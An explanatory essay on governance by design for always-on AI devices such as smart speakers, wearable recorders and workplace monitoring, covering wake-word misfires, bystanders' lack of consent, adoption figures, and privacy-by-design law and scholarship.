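# Governance by Design for Always-On AI in Homes and Workplaces

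## What always-on AI systems are and whom they sense

An always-on AI system is a device or program whose sensors or logging run continuously, whether or not anyone has addressed it. Smart speakers, home cameras, recording wristbands, smart glasses, meeting recorders and software that logs what employees do at their computers can all qualify. Companies and researchers also call this "ambient" or "pervasive" AI. Governance by design is the attempt to enforce rules or values, such as privacy and human control, through the design of these systems before they reach homes and workplaces.

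A chatbot session begins with a person's request, and the words the company receives are usually that person's. An always-on speaker starts sensing when somebody plugs it in, and its microphones pick up everyone within range. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *Why the Need for Governing Ambient Intelligence Has Never Been More Urgent* (2025), describes technology that "no longer waits to be engaged". Chatbots and always-on speakers can use the same AI model but differ in their sensing. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* list Alexa+ as available both on a website, where it works as a chatbot, and on speakers, which monitor a room all day.

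The idea dates from Weiser (1991), who argued in *The Computer for the 21st Century* that the most profound technologies disappear from notice, as writing and electric motors had, and that computers should do the same. His group at the research laboratory PARC was building electronic notes, tablets and wall displays, and aimed to put hundreds of computers in each room. The article imagines a morning when an alarm clock detects a sleeper's restless rolling and offers coffee. Weiser also warned that a single rogue device in a room "could potentially record everything that happened there". He proposed cryptography as the remedy, provided that engineers built it in from the outset. Amazon (2026) now sells much the same vision in similar words, describing products that "disappear into the background, always ready".

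### From microphone to action

An always-on AI system processes a sound in up to eight stages: a sensor, a short local buffer, a trigger, transcription or recognition, transfer to a server, stored memory, inference, and action. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, traced most of these stages in a first-generation Amazon Echo speaker by taking full control of the device and decrypting its traffic. The speaker ran 2019 software and the details will have changed, but Amazon still describes the same general sequence.

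The Echo's microphones ran all the time. A small program on the device compared incoming sound with the wake word, a spoken trigger such as "Alexa", and gave each candidate a score between 0 and 1. The device accepted sounds that scored above 0.57. It classed those between 0.1 and 0.57 as a "near miss" and sent nothing. The threshold for acceptance dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or carrying a call.

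When the device accepted a sound as the wake word, a light came on and it began streaming audio to Amazon, starting about half a second before the wake word. That half-second must have come from a buffer, a short stretch of recent sound that the device keeps overwriting. A more powerful recognition system on Amazon's servers then checked for the wake word again. If it found none, the stream stopped, though by then at least a second or two of speech had left the house. If it found the wake word, the servers transcribed the request, worked out an answer and returned it as a sound file.

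Newer assistants also retain information about users, draw inferences from it, and take actions. Amazon says it links requests to the customer's account, may remember that a customer likes Thai food when they next want a restaurant, and uses interactions to train its models. Assistants can also infer things a person never told the device. Amazon's wearable recorder Bee, for instance, reports trends in the wearer's mood and changes in their relationships. Assistants' actions range from answering a question to placing an order.

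Cameras follow a similar chain, with image recognition in place of transcription. The order of the stages can vary. The Echo sent audio to a server for transcription, but a device with enough computing power can transcribe audio or recognize images itself (on-device processing), so raw audio or video need not leave it.

### Why wake words misfire

Raising the detection threshold makes a device less likely to record people who did not call it, but more likely to ignore people who did. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), a study of wake-word detection, uses the threshold that misses the fewest wake words while producing no more than 0.5 false alarms per hour of other speech. At that limit, six hours of talk and television would produce up to three false alarms a day, before any second check on a server. This is a research setting, not a product specification, but someone has to choose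 such a number for every smart speaker on sale.

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest early measurement of smart speaker activations without a wake word. The team put speakers running four companies' assistants in an insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series, more than a million words. They did this twice in the United States and twice in the United Kingdom. They used a camera to detect the activation lights and monitored network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, the cloud logs of recordings. They counted a misactivation when a speaker lit up and the subtitles contained no wake word.

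Dubois and colleagues' headline figure of 0.95 misactivations an hour applies only to a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during one series, *Riverdale*. Across all the material in the American test, the worst speaker, Harman Kardon's Invoke running Microsoft's Cortana, misactivated at 54 distinct points over two playings combined, or about one for every two and a half hours of television. Most misactivations lasted a few seconds, but one in ten on Apple's HomePod lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch something private. These results replaced preliminary findings that the team had put online before improving its analysis.

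Some of the phrases that activated the devices resembled the wake word, but many did not. "Pickle" activated devices set to "Echo", "I messed up" activated those set to "Alexa", and "I'm sorry" activated those set to "Amazon". A clip that activated a device once often failed to do so when replayed. Spanish dialogue, heavy accents and mumbled lines seemed to cause more errors, so people who speak accented English may experience more of them. The team found no evidence of deliberate recording or secret wake words.

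Schönherr and colleagues ran a comparable test on 11 speakers and got a different ranking. Cortana did badly in both tests, but the HomePod misfired 51 times in the American part of the Dubois test and only 8 times over a longer stretch of audio in Schönherr's. Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap. Schönherr's team excluded close variants of the wake word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa", which the Dubois team counted as errors. Schönherr's team also replayed every candidate ten times to confirm it. Neither study is therefore a safe basis for ranking speakers.

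The second check, on the server, was only a partial safeguard. Depending on the wake word, it also accepted about half of the accidental triggers, though Microsoft's accepted only 8 of 197. Schönherr's team also used recordings of real dinner parties, each with two hosts and two guests. In 24 hours of these recordings, a speaker set to the wake word "Amazon" triggered falsely ten times, and one set to "Alexa" once.

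Both studies tested speakers that are now old, using recorded sound with no household present, but false wake-ups are still a problem. *Not All Speech Is Intent*, a 2026 paper by Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav of Samsung's American research arm, calls them "a persistent challenge". It also explains that a later check can miss the error because speech recognition may turn an unclear sound into the nearest valid phrase. A line from a television drama can then reach the check as a clear and plausible command.

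Their own remedy learns from what users do next, such as falling silent or saying "stop". They tested it on 3,667 interactions from a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 were unintentional. Because this was a test collection, that share does not show how often unintended activations happen in homes. At one setting, adding the remedy raised the share of unintended activations the system intercepted from 25 to 41 per cent. Without it, a more aggressive setting intercepted 55 per cent but also refused about a fifth of the genuine requests that came with noise or other complications.

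Some developers hope to detect directly whether a person is talking to the device or to somebody else. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) reports a false-trigger rate of 2.1 per cent for such a detector, rising to 7.8 per cent with a television on.

False triggers have also led to litigation. *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit* (Thubron) describes a class action over what the industry calls "false accepts", in which users alleged that Google recorded them without a wake word and used the recordings for advertising. Apple had agreed in early 2025 to pay $95 million over similar claims about Siri. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and the payments are weak evidence of how often the errors happen. The deadline for claims on the Google settlement was in late August 2026, according to *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here*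 (Weaver, 2026).

### Three degrees of always-on

Always-on systems differ in what triggers them to record and in what they do afterwards. Echo speakers listen continuously but, when they work as intended, send speech to a server only after they detect a wake word. Some features have loosened this limit. Follow Up Mode, which Amazon switches on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, accepts further requests without a repeated wake word, and owners can set some Echo models to react to breaking glass or a smoke alarm.

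Other systems record speech continuously, without a trigger for each utterance. Amazon describes one such device, Bee, as a wearable that captures conversations throughout the day and builds up a picture of the wearer's life. One press of a button starts recording and another stops it, and BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* adds that recording ends after 15 minutes of silence. Bee therefore captures everything that anyone says during a session, which can be long. ETV Bharat's *Amazon Launches Bee Frontier And Bee Eclipse* (2026) covers two newer models: a wristband with noise-filtering microphones for places like a busy restaurant or an open office, and a card that sticks to the back of a phone. Amazon says both turn speech into text-based notes as people talk and then delete the audio. Wake-word errors don't arise on these devices because they are designed to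 record everyone nearby.

Smart glasses could spread continuous sensing further. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market figures showing that shipments of models without displays more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, then more than doubled in 2025.

Proactive agents act or make suggestions without waiting for a request. When a Bee wearer mentions in conversation that a meeting needs arranging, the software can draft the email or create the calendar invitation. Amazon says Bee can "handle it for you", a phrase that doesn't specify how much Bee does before the wearer approves it. Gao and colleagues still list proactive assistance under human control as a direction for future research.

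One household can easily own all three kinds, and they can connect to each other. ETV Bharat reports that Bee now links to Alexa+, so a speaker at home can read back the summary of a meeting that a wristband captured at work. Things the wearer mentions aloud may also appear as shopping suggestions on Amazon's home page.

### The people within range

Dubois and colleagues count anyone within microphone range as a potential victim, and point out that a speaker can record people who never accepted its privacy policy. The buyer accepted the policy, holds the account and can play back the recordings. A co-resident may not have chosen the device or have access to the account. A child cannot weigh the terms. A guest may not notice the device, while a domestic worker may know where it is and have to work beside it anyway.

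A bystander is a person whom a device senses but who neither owns nor controls it. Smart speakers are designed to respond to bystanders. Schönherr and colleagues note that manufacturers expect friends and visitors to use the devices, and that voice profiles help the assistant tell people apart but do not stop it from waking for a stranger.

At work, the employer usually chooses the system and its settings, and employees are sensed because they work in the room. In both homes and workplaces, the manufacturer builds the device and sets defaults such as the wake-word threshold, while the service provider runs the servers and holds the data. Amazon does both for the Echo. Outside developers of add-on services may also get the content of a request, and human reviewers check a very small sample of interactions. Even owners are often unclear about how this works. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices*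 (2025) cites studies in which users were generally confused about when speakers record and what they capture.

### A kitchen and a meeting

These people appear together in two invented situations. In the first, a couple keep a speaker with a camera on the kitchen counter. One of them bought it and holds the account. Their child talks to it, a cleaner works near it once a week, and one evening a friend comes to dinner. Business Today describes one such device on sale, Amazon's $249.99 Echo Studio with Home Camera, which recognises cereal boxes for reordering and lets its owner check the room remotely through an app.

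If a smart speaker mistakes a dinner guest's "I messed up" for "Alexa", its light comes on and it sends the next few seconds of audio to Amazon. The account holder can later find and delete the recording, but the guest may never learn that it exists. A cleaner can be observed without any such error, because the account holder can look in on the kitchen from anywhere while the cleaner is working.

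The second situation is an office meeting between a manager, an employee and an outside client. The manager switches on an AI recorder, such as a meeting program or a wearable. Amazon, for example, advertises a template for its Bee wearable that turns a salesperson's client meeting into next steps. The recorder transcribes and summarises the conversation, lists who promised what and drafts a follow-up email. The employee could object only by contradicting the manager in front of the client. The client has no contract with the recorder's maker and may not learn of the recording until the summary arrives. Because the manager turned the recorder on deliberately, a better wake-word detector would not protect the employee or the client.

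## How these systems come to be adopted

Only the partner who bought the kitchen speaker and the manager who switched on the meeting recorder chose the technology. Statistics on the spread of always-on systems mostly count people who made that choice, and they leave out the cleaner, the dinner guest, the employee and the client.

"Adoption" can mean buying a system, accepting it or being exposed to it. A buyer pays and agrees to terms. Someone who accepts a system knows roughly what it does and is willing to live with it, whether or not they paid for it. A person can be exposed to a system just by being in the room, without deciding anything. A buyer can later stop accepting a system, for instance when an update changes what it does.

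Anyone who argues from consent needs to say whether they mean buying a device, accepting how the company handles recordings, or agreeing to be recorded in someone else's home. If a third of Americans have a smart speaker, then many people bought one, but not all of them necessarily accept the company's practices, and the figure is no evidence about their guests. TechRadar's *The great privacy revolt* describes new LG televisions that can record in the background. LG asks owners to notify anyone who comes into their home, which leaves the buyer responsible for everyone else's consent.

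### Routes into homes and workplaces

Consent arguments usually assume a purchase, but smart speaker sales are falling. The market research firm TechInsights forecast in *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) that worldwide shipments of smart speakers and displays would fall by 6 per cent that year, partly because owners were keeping their devices for longer.

When a device is a gift, the buyer is not the account holder. The recipient still agrees to the terms during set-up, but by then the device is out of its box and the giver may be watching, so refusing is more awkward than never buying one.

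A software update can put AI into a device bought years earlier. In January 2026 Amazon began moving Prime subscribers from the original Alexa to Alexa+ without asking them. Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, reported that many users on Reddit noticed only when their speaker's voice or behaviour changed, and that they objected more to the lack of choice than to the product. According to TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*, customers could not decline beforehand but could go back afterwards by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+", although some said the command didn't work.

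Complaints on Reddit can't show what share of customers objected, and some users liked the new assistant, but the upgrade affected many people. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* expected 22.7 per cent of the US population to use Alexa in 2026 and predicted that the upgrade would reach most of them. Amazon has since upgraded US owners of compatible Fire TV devices in the same way, whether or not they subscribe to Prime.

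Bundling often accompanies updates. Alexa+ on Echo speakers is included in a Prime subscription and otherwise costs $19.99 a month. A household that joined Prime for fast delivery also gets the assistant, and saves no money by turning it down.

Landlords can install devices before a tenant arrives. In 2020 Amazon launched Alexa for Residential, a service that let building managers set up and run Echo speakers in rented flats. Amazon said at the time that managers would have no access to residents' recordings and that it would delete those recordings daily. A tenant can unplug a speaker, but a camera at the building's only entrance is harder to avoid.

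An employer can adopt a system for a whole workforce with one contract. An article in Social Europe arguing for collective bargaining over such systems says that workers who hear about one shortly before installation have no meaningful influence over it. These workers are exposed to the system from the first day, and the employer may treat their continued attendance as acceptance.

### Figures for homes

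Amazon's numbers for Alexa+ are hard to interpret. In January 2026 Amazon said the assistant had "scaled to tens of millions of customers". Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* used the same phrase for customers who could opt in to the upgrade, which would include people who never did. About a month after the general US launch in February, an Amazon executive said more clearly in Modern Retail's *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases on Alexa+* that tens of millions of members were already using it.

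Much larger figures followed, but they seem to count users of a different product. Observer's *Andy Jassy Needs Alexa to Close the Sale* (2026) reported that more than 350 million customers had used Alexa in the past 12 months. That figure is almost certainly for Alexa for Shopping, an assistant on Amazon's website and app that was called Rufus until May 2026. Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) puts that assistant's total at 350 million at the end of July and 400 million by late October. People can use it on a phone without owning an Amazon device.

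On October 28 Amazon (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using "the new Alexa experiences", which could cover both products. The spring figure of tens of millions therefore remains the best one for Alexa+ alone. It is a count of customers, although the executive who gave it also described Alexa as built "for the whole household, not just one person".

Surveys of device ownership in the United States disagree because they use different questions and count different groups. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is a survey of 5,119 adults about devices in their homes that use AI. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) covers 2,050 people aged 12 and over. The market research firm Parks Associates counts households with internet access. Its speaker figure, which appears in Advanced Television's *AI redefining the smart speaker market* (2026),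 includes smart displays, and its camera figure, from *New consumer research highlights rising interest in security services*, covers all types of smart cameras. PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults by the website Reviews.org.

| Device | Share | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | 35% | US adults | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
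| Smart speaker | 39% | Americans aged 12+ | Edison Research, January 2026 |
| Smart speaker or display | 50% | US internet households | Advanced Television, August 2026 |
| Doorbell with AI features | 18% | US adults | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| Video doorbell | 27% | US internet households | Parks Associates, undated |
| Video doorbell | 39% | US households | PetaPixel, April 2026 |
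| Smart camera | 33% | US internet households | Parks Associates, undated |

The highest doorbell figure is more than twice the lowest. Pew counted only doorbells that their owners said had AI features, which probably explains part of the gap, since some owners won't know whether theirs do. Edison has the longest series on speaker ownership, which stayed between 33 and 36 per cent from 2021 to 2025 and then rose to 39 per cent, or about 112 million people. This rise is compatible with falling shipments if people keep their old speakers, and TechInsights' forecast also covers the whole world.

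Less data is available on wearable and meeting recorders, and it comes from the sellers. Plaud, which makes small clip-on and card-shaped recorders, said in 2025 that it had sold more than a million. Otter.ai, whose software joins and transcribes meetings, said the same year that it had about 25 million users. Both figures are old for such a young market, and both cover only the people who own the recorder or hold the account. If one Otter user records a meeting with four colleagues who don't use it, the user figure includes only one of the five people recorded.

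### Figures for workplaces

The most recent figures on employers in the European Union come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick opinion survey that the European Commission published on October 14, 2026. It covers small and medium-sized firms and "mid-caps", the next size up. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 42 per cent of these firms already use AI or algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors, evaluates or disciplines workers), and another 21 per cent plan to.

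About 15 per cent of the surveyed firms use AI to monitor performance, or 36 per cent of the 42 per cent that use AI at all. The Brussels Times gives the 36 per cent as a share of firms that use AI, while RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) describes it as a share of all firms interviewed. The Brussels Times must be right, because the same list of applications gives 47 per cent for customer service, which is higher than the share of all firms that use AI for anything.

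Even that 15 per cent is not a count of always-on systems. Algorithmic management includes tools without AI and tools that only make recommendations, as RTTNews notes. Both a weekly sales dashboard and software that logs every keystroke could count as performance monitoring. Most of the firms using these tools described their use as limited and experimental. The survey also leaves out the largest employers.

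Surveys of workers come closer to measuring exposure. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* describes an EU survey of more than 70,000 workers in 2024 and 2025. Of those surveyed, 37 per cent said their employer tracked their working hours, 36 per cent said it monitored when they entered and left, and about a quarter worked under algorithmic management. A European Parliament research study, EPRS (2025), cites two surveys with much higher estimates of algorithmic management. One found that it affected 42.3 per cent of EU workers, ranging from 27 per cent in Greece to 70 per cent in Denmark, and the other put the share at 51.3 per cent. Different definitions probably account for much of the spread. The 42.3 per cent of workers also measures something different from the 42 per cent of firms in the Flash Eurobarometer.

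General figures for AI use at work don't measure always-on systems. In August 2026, 44 per cent of employed respondents to a European Central Bank survey used AI at work at least weekly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Gallup regularly asks American employees a similar question. Both surveys cover tools that workers choose to use, but an employee who has never opened a chatbot can still spend the day under monitoring software. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that only 30 per cent of the 70,000 workers surveyed used AI tools, fewer than had their hours tracked.

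### Why people who worry still adopt

Pew found that 71 per cent of American adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and that 35 per cent have a smart speaker. These two groups could overlap by as little as 6 per cent of adults, so the figures are not enough to conclude that people ignore their own worries. Researchers have to study individuals to explain why worried people adopt these systems.

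For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub asked 17 smart speaker users to keep diaries and then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had chosen not to have a speaker. Many of the non-users saw no use for one or did not trust the companies. The users voiced few privacy concerns, often because they did not fully understand the risks. Some had kningly traded privacy for convenience, and others felt that they had little privacy left to lose. They rarely used the privacy controls, which did not fit how they used the speakers.

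With only 34 participants, the study can describe kinds of reasoning but not how common each is. It also predates the 2019 news that human reviewers listened to some recordings, and it concerns speakers far simpler than today's. Its account of non-users resembles a finding in the full report on Pew's 2026 survey, in which six in ten people who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited privacy or accuracy (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Chatbots aren't always-on, but much of the apparent caution about both technologies may be indifference.

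Companies tend to explain adoption as a convenience trade-off, in which people knowingly give up some privacy for a service they think is worth it. This is surely true of some buyers. A hands-free assistant is useful to a cook with wet hands, and more so to someone who can't easily reach a switch. But *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) challenges this as a general account. In its survey of 1,506 American adults, 91% disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for companies collecting information about them without their knowledge.

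The "privacy paradox" is the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) tested it in an experiment with 3,108 MIT undergraduates who were choosing digital wallets for free bitcoin. Students who said they cared about privacy often chose whatever took the least effort. Many also gave away their friends' email addresses when offered a free pizza, a small example of the bystander problem. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that there is no real contradiction, because a person can value privacy in general and still judge a particular disclosure to be low-risk. On this view, a purchase reveals little about how much the buyer values privacy.

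Draper and Turow offer a third explanation in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), which is that people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In the 2015 survey, 58 per cent of respondents fitted that description. Draper and Turow argue that this resignation is a reasonable response to the situation, and that companies encourage it with soothing assurances, jargon and misleading labels. Similarly, about six in ten adults in Pew's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) doubted that anything they did would make much difference.

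Resignation probably explains why people keep a smart speaker better than it explains why they buy one. Nobody needs a speaker the way many people need a phone or an email account, so a shopper who distrusts Amazon can choose not to buy an Echo. A customer whose speaker suddenly changes after purchase has already paid for it and connected it to their lights, and giving it up takes more effort than keeping it. The three explanations also assume that the person chose the device. A cleaner who worries about somebody else's camera but works in front of it did not choose the camera, so their behavior isn't paradoxical.

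### What each explanation implies for design

Better information helps when ignorance is the cause, as it sometimes is. For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers and found that almost half did not know that the companies kept their recordings permanently and that users could review them. A plain notice could fix that. But information can also mislead. In the MIT experiment, reassuring but irrelevant details about privacy protection made students less likely to avoid surveillance.

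If people are making a genuine trade, designers should offer them more than one option. Offering an assistant that works equally well without storing recordings would show how many customers prefer to have their recordings stored. Sales figures don't measure that preference when customers must either accept storage or go without the assistant.

If a small amount of effort is enough to change what people choose, the default setting matters more than the explanation that comes with it. If Amazon had asked Prime members before upgrading their assistant, those who did nothing would have kept the old one.

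More disclosure may not help resigned users and may even harm them. People in the 2015 survey who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to give up data for a discount when offered a realistic example of such a trade. Someone who already believes they have no control needs a limit that works without their effort, such as a speaker that cannot send certain data, and reason to believe the company won't remove it in a later update.

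Informing the buyer protects guests only if the buyer acts on the information. Some buyers might, since the owners whom Malkin and colleagues surveyed were more protective of recordings of children and guests than of their own recordings, which they did not consider especially sensitive.

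## What governance by design means

*Saving Governance-By-Design* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2018) defines governance by design as the purposeful effort to use technology to embed values. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) widens "values" to "values or policies". For example, a speaker built so that it cannot send certain recordings protects a dinner guest even if its owner never thinks about guests.

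The word "purposeful" excludes side effects, such as smart speakers' apparent trouble with accents, which results from their design but seems unintended. *Regulation by Design* (Prifti, Morley and colleagues, 2024), a review of 174 papers, separates what a designer builds a product to do from how the product affects people in use.

The definition doesn't require the value to be good. *Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2018) begins with the "surveillance by design" of the mid-1990s, when the US Congress required telecommunications networks to give law enforcement access to certain user information. An employer who installs software that locks a computer after five idle minutes and alerts a manager is also governing by design.

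### Punishment, pledges, settings and privacy

A law that only punishes harm applies after the harm has happened. The users who sued Google and Apple over accidental recordings sought money after the recordings had been made. A design rule could have made the recordings less likely, for instance by requiring smart speakers to complete every wake-word check before any audio left the house. Katyal (2022), in *Lex Reformatica*, favours such advance measures over later remedies. Law and design can also work together, since a legislature can require a particular design and the prospect of damages can push a company to change its design.

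An ethics pledge describes how a company intends to behave but doesn't change the product. In 2002 the online advertising company DoubleClick promised several state attorneys general that it would keep different clients' data separate. Frischmann and Ohm (2023) point out in *Governance Seams* that keeping this promise required DoubleClick to build technical and organisational barriers, which an auditor could then inspect. Those barriers, rather than the promise alone, were governance by design. United Nations University's article on ambient intelligence similarly calls for binding standards to replace advisory codes.

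User settings are part of a product's design, but they leave the decision to whoever controls the account. If a kitchen speaker has a setting to delete recordings after a day, the account holder decides whether a guest's voice stays on Amazon's servers. The designer makes that decision for everyone if the speaker always deletes them. Designers also govern through settings when they choose the default, the available options and who may change the settings.

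Privacy by design applies the same method to a single value, privacy, which dominates the research. Of the 174 papers that Prifti and colleagues reviewed, 89 had privacy as their goal and 28 had data protection. The papers had about 20 goals in all, including safety, fairness and the ability to contest a decision. These goals can conflict, and someone who considers only privacy would miss the conflict. A kitchen camera that deletes its video every hour protects the cleaner's privacy, but it also destroys footage that could clear the cleaner of a theft accusation.

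### From *Lex Informatica* to Article 25

The idea that design can act like law comes from scholarship on the early internet. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1998) argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on the people who use a network, and that policymakers should recognise and use these rules. The title alludes to *lex mercatoria*, the customs that medieval merchants developed across borders without a common sovereign. In Reidenberg's sense, the Echo's wake-word threshold was a rule that no legislature had voted on, and it determined which speech left a kitchen.

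Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) made the argument famous. Lessig described four forces that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which includes software. Law can also work through the other three. A government that wants drivers to wear seat belts can fine those who don't, pay for a campaign that makes them feel irresponsible, subsidise insurance for those who do, or require cars that won't start until the driver is buckled in.

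According to Grimmelmann (2005), the most urgent claim in Lessig's book is that technical decisions will have the force of law while defying many of our assumptions about law. A driver can break a speed limit and then explain to a judge that a passenger was bleeding, but a car that cannot exceed the limit removes that option. Cohen (2023) treats Reidenberg's article and Lessig's book as the founding texts of technology law, but adds that the field also inherited blind spots from them that persist today. Katyal criticises many internet scholars of the period for distrusting regulation and paying too little attention to how its absence would harm privacy and equality.

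In *Privacy by Design*, Langheinrich (2001) drew on Lessig to write six principles for what are now always-on systems. Langheinrich expected these systems to be everywhere and hard to notice, to sense more and more about people, perhaps even stress or excitement, and to give their owners a searchable memory of everything that happened nearby. The principles were notice, choice and consent, anonymity or pseudonymity, proximity and locality, security, and access and recourse. Most came from the fair information practices that underlie much of the world's privacy law.

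Langheinrich illustrated the principles with hypothetical designs. To give notice, an office building could broadcast a machine-readable list of the kinds of data it collected, and visitors' devices would check the list at the door. The list would mention audio recording once, however many microphones there were. Consent required a real alternative to leaving, so a meeting recorder might mute the voices and blur the faces of people who refused.

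Under the proximity principle, a coffee cup with a microphone would record only while its owner was present, so an owner who left it in a colleague's office could not later hear what the colleague had said about them. Under the locality principle, data would stay in the building or room where a device collected it. To find out what a printer had printed, for example, a person would have to stand next to it.

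Langheinrich proposed these principles but did not test them. They were meant only to prevent accidents and help well-meaning people respect each other's privacy, since determined spies would always find a way around them. Today's products fit some of the principles better than others. A Bee wristband largely meets the proximity principle, because its wearer is normally in the room, but it departs from locality as soon as it sends a conversation to a server. Langheinrich recognized this problem, noting that people who accept a friend's perfect memory may still object when the friend plays a recording to strangers.

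A later article with the same title, *Privacy by Design* (2010), gives the usual argument for starting early. Hidden dangers are very hard to remove after engineers have settled the basic design, and fixing them takes laborious patches. Ann Cavoukian, then the information and privacy commissioner of Ontario, had turned this approach into seven principles for organisations in 2009:

1. Prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them.
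2. Make privacy the default setting.
3. Embed privacy in the design of systems and business practices.
4. Keep full functionality, so that privacy does not come at the expense of other goals.
5. Protect data from collection to deletion.
6. Keep practices visible and open to checking.
7. Respect users and put their interests first.

The second principle would probably make the most difference in the kitchen, because many people keep the default settings. The fourth is the most doubtful. Designers can sometimes avoid a trade-off, but no setting on the kitchen camera both deletes the footage and keeps it as evidence for the cleaner. The seventh puts users first, which leaves out the cleaner, who isn't a user.

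Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, made data protection by design a legal duty. An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must adopt technical and organisational measures that implement the law's principles, when it plans the processing and while it carries it out. The measures must be appropriate to the risks, and the organisation may consider cost and the state of the technology. By default, it may process only the data that each specific purpose requires. That limit covers how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them.

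As Prifti and colleagues note, this duty falls on organisations, not designers. The distinction hardly matters for an Echo at home, because Amazon both builds the device and processes its data. It matters more at work, where an employer that buys a meeting recorder must comply with Article 25 but usually can't redesign the product. A manufacturer that never handles the recordings has no duty under the article, and the regulation's preamble only encourages it to take data protection into account.

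### Four dysfunctions and four rules

In *Saving Governance-By-Design*, Mulligan and Bamberger argue that governments and companies increasingly make policy through technology, and that existing institutions are badly prepared for it. From four case studies of what they call "design wars", they identify four recurring dysfunctions and propose a rule to address each.

Governance by design tends to overreach. Designers and officials adopt broad technical fixes that cannot balance competing interests or adapt when circumstances change. A smart speaker that protected a child's privacy by ignoring unfamiliar voices, for example, would also ignore a babysitter who needed to call for help. Mulligan and Bamberger's rule is to design with modesty and restraint, so that people can change course later.

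Governance by design also favours one or a few values and neglects others, particularly broad human rights. The corresponding rule is to give priority to human and public rights. In 2025, Mulligan and Bamberger added that a system can affect several rights at once, and that the setting determines which ones are important. For example, a recorder may raise concerns about privacy in a kitchen and about freedom to organise in an office.

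Courts, legislatures and agencies often have too little technical expertise to regulate technology, and their procedures fit it poorly. The proposed remedy is to give regulators broad authority, competence and access to engineers. In 2025 the two scholars opposed a single new AI agency, because a few very rich companies could capture it and because existing agencies already know their fields. On this view, a labour regulator with technical staff should oversee the office recorder.

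The last dysfunction is that decisions affecting the public are made in private, or through processes that make a technical choice look inevitable. Of the papers that Prifti and colleagues reviewed, 103 present designers as the regulators and only 36 present policymakers that way. Mulligan and Bamberger respond that policymaking must stay public. Publishing technical documents is not enough for them, because people also need to see that a choice is political. The US Census Bureau did something like this before it changed how it protects respondents' privacy. It published sample data produced with different versions of the new technique, so that users of its statistics could see what they would lose under each. A speaker company could likewise publish how many requests its device would miss, and how many private conversations it would record, at several wake-word thresholds.

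The rules can conflict. Mulligan and Bamberger want designers to make value choices visible and configurable for deployers and users wherever possible. In the office meeting, the deployer is the employer, and a highly configurable recorder gives more choices to the manager and none to the client. Protecting the client's rights may require a limit that the manager cannot change, which makes the recorder less configurable.

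Case studies can show that these dysfunctions occur, but not how common they are or whether the rules would fix them. The 2025 article finds the principles reflected in the Biden administration's AI policies, some of which Mulligan worked on as a White House official. A government can evidently adopt this approach, but President Trump revoked the main executive order on his first day back in office.

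### Seams and friction

Frischmann and Ohm propose a more specific design idea, the governance seam, which is a physical, technical or social boundary where people can see and control what passes. Seams work through friction-in-design, a delay, step or barrier that designers deliberately add to a system. Frischmann and Ohm avoid the phrase "friction by design" because friction, unlike privacy or security, is not worth having for its own sake.

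Some friction governs people directly, as when a speed bump slows every car without anyone deciding which cars to slow. A front door instead creates a seam, where the people inside can decide whom to admit. Frischmann and Ohm observe that both the custom of knocking and the legal rule that police must knock and announce themselves depend on the existence of a door. Anonymous exam marking uses a less visible seam. A registrar keeps the names separate from the marks, and the professor sees numbers instead of names until the marking is finished.

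They describe four functions of a seam. It shows people that a boundary exists, lets them observe what crosses it, gives separate systems a defined way to connect, and lets someone restrict how information spreads. They consider observation the minimum. A light on the kitchen speaker shows the guest that audio is leaving the room, but by then the guest can do little about it.

Frischmann and Ohm argue mostly from examples, but they cite experimental evidence for friction. In a series of studies, security warnings that interrupted people and required a response changed behaviour more than warnings people could ignore. Those studies concerned people at computers, so they are weaker evidence about families and guests in a kitchen.

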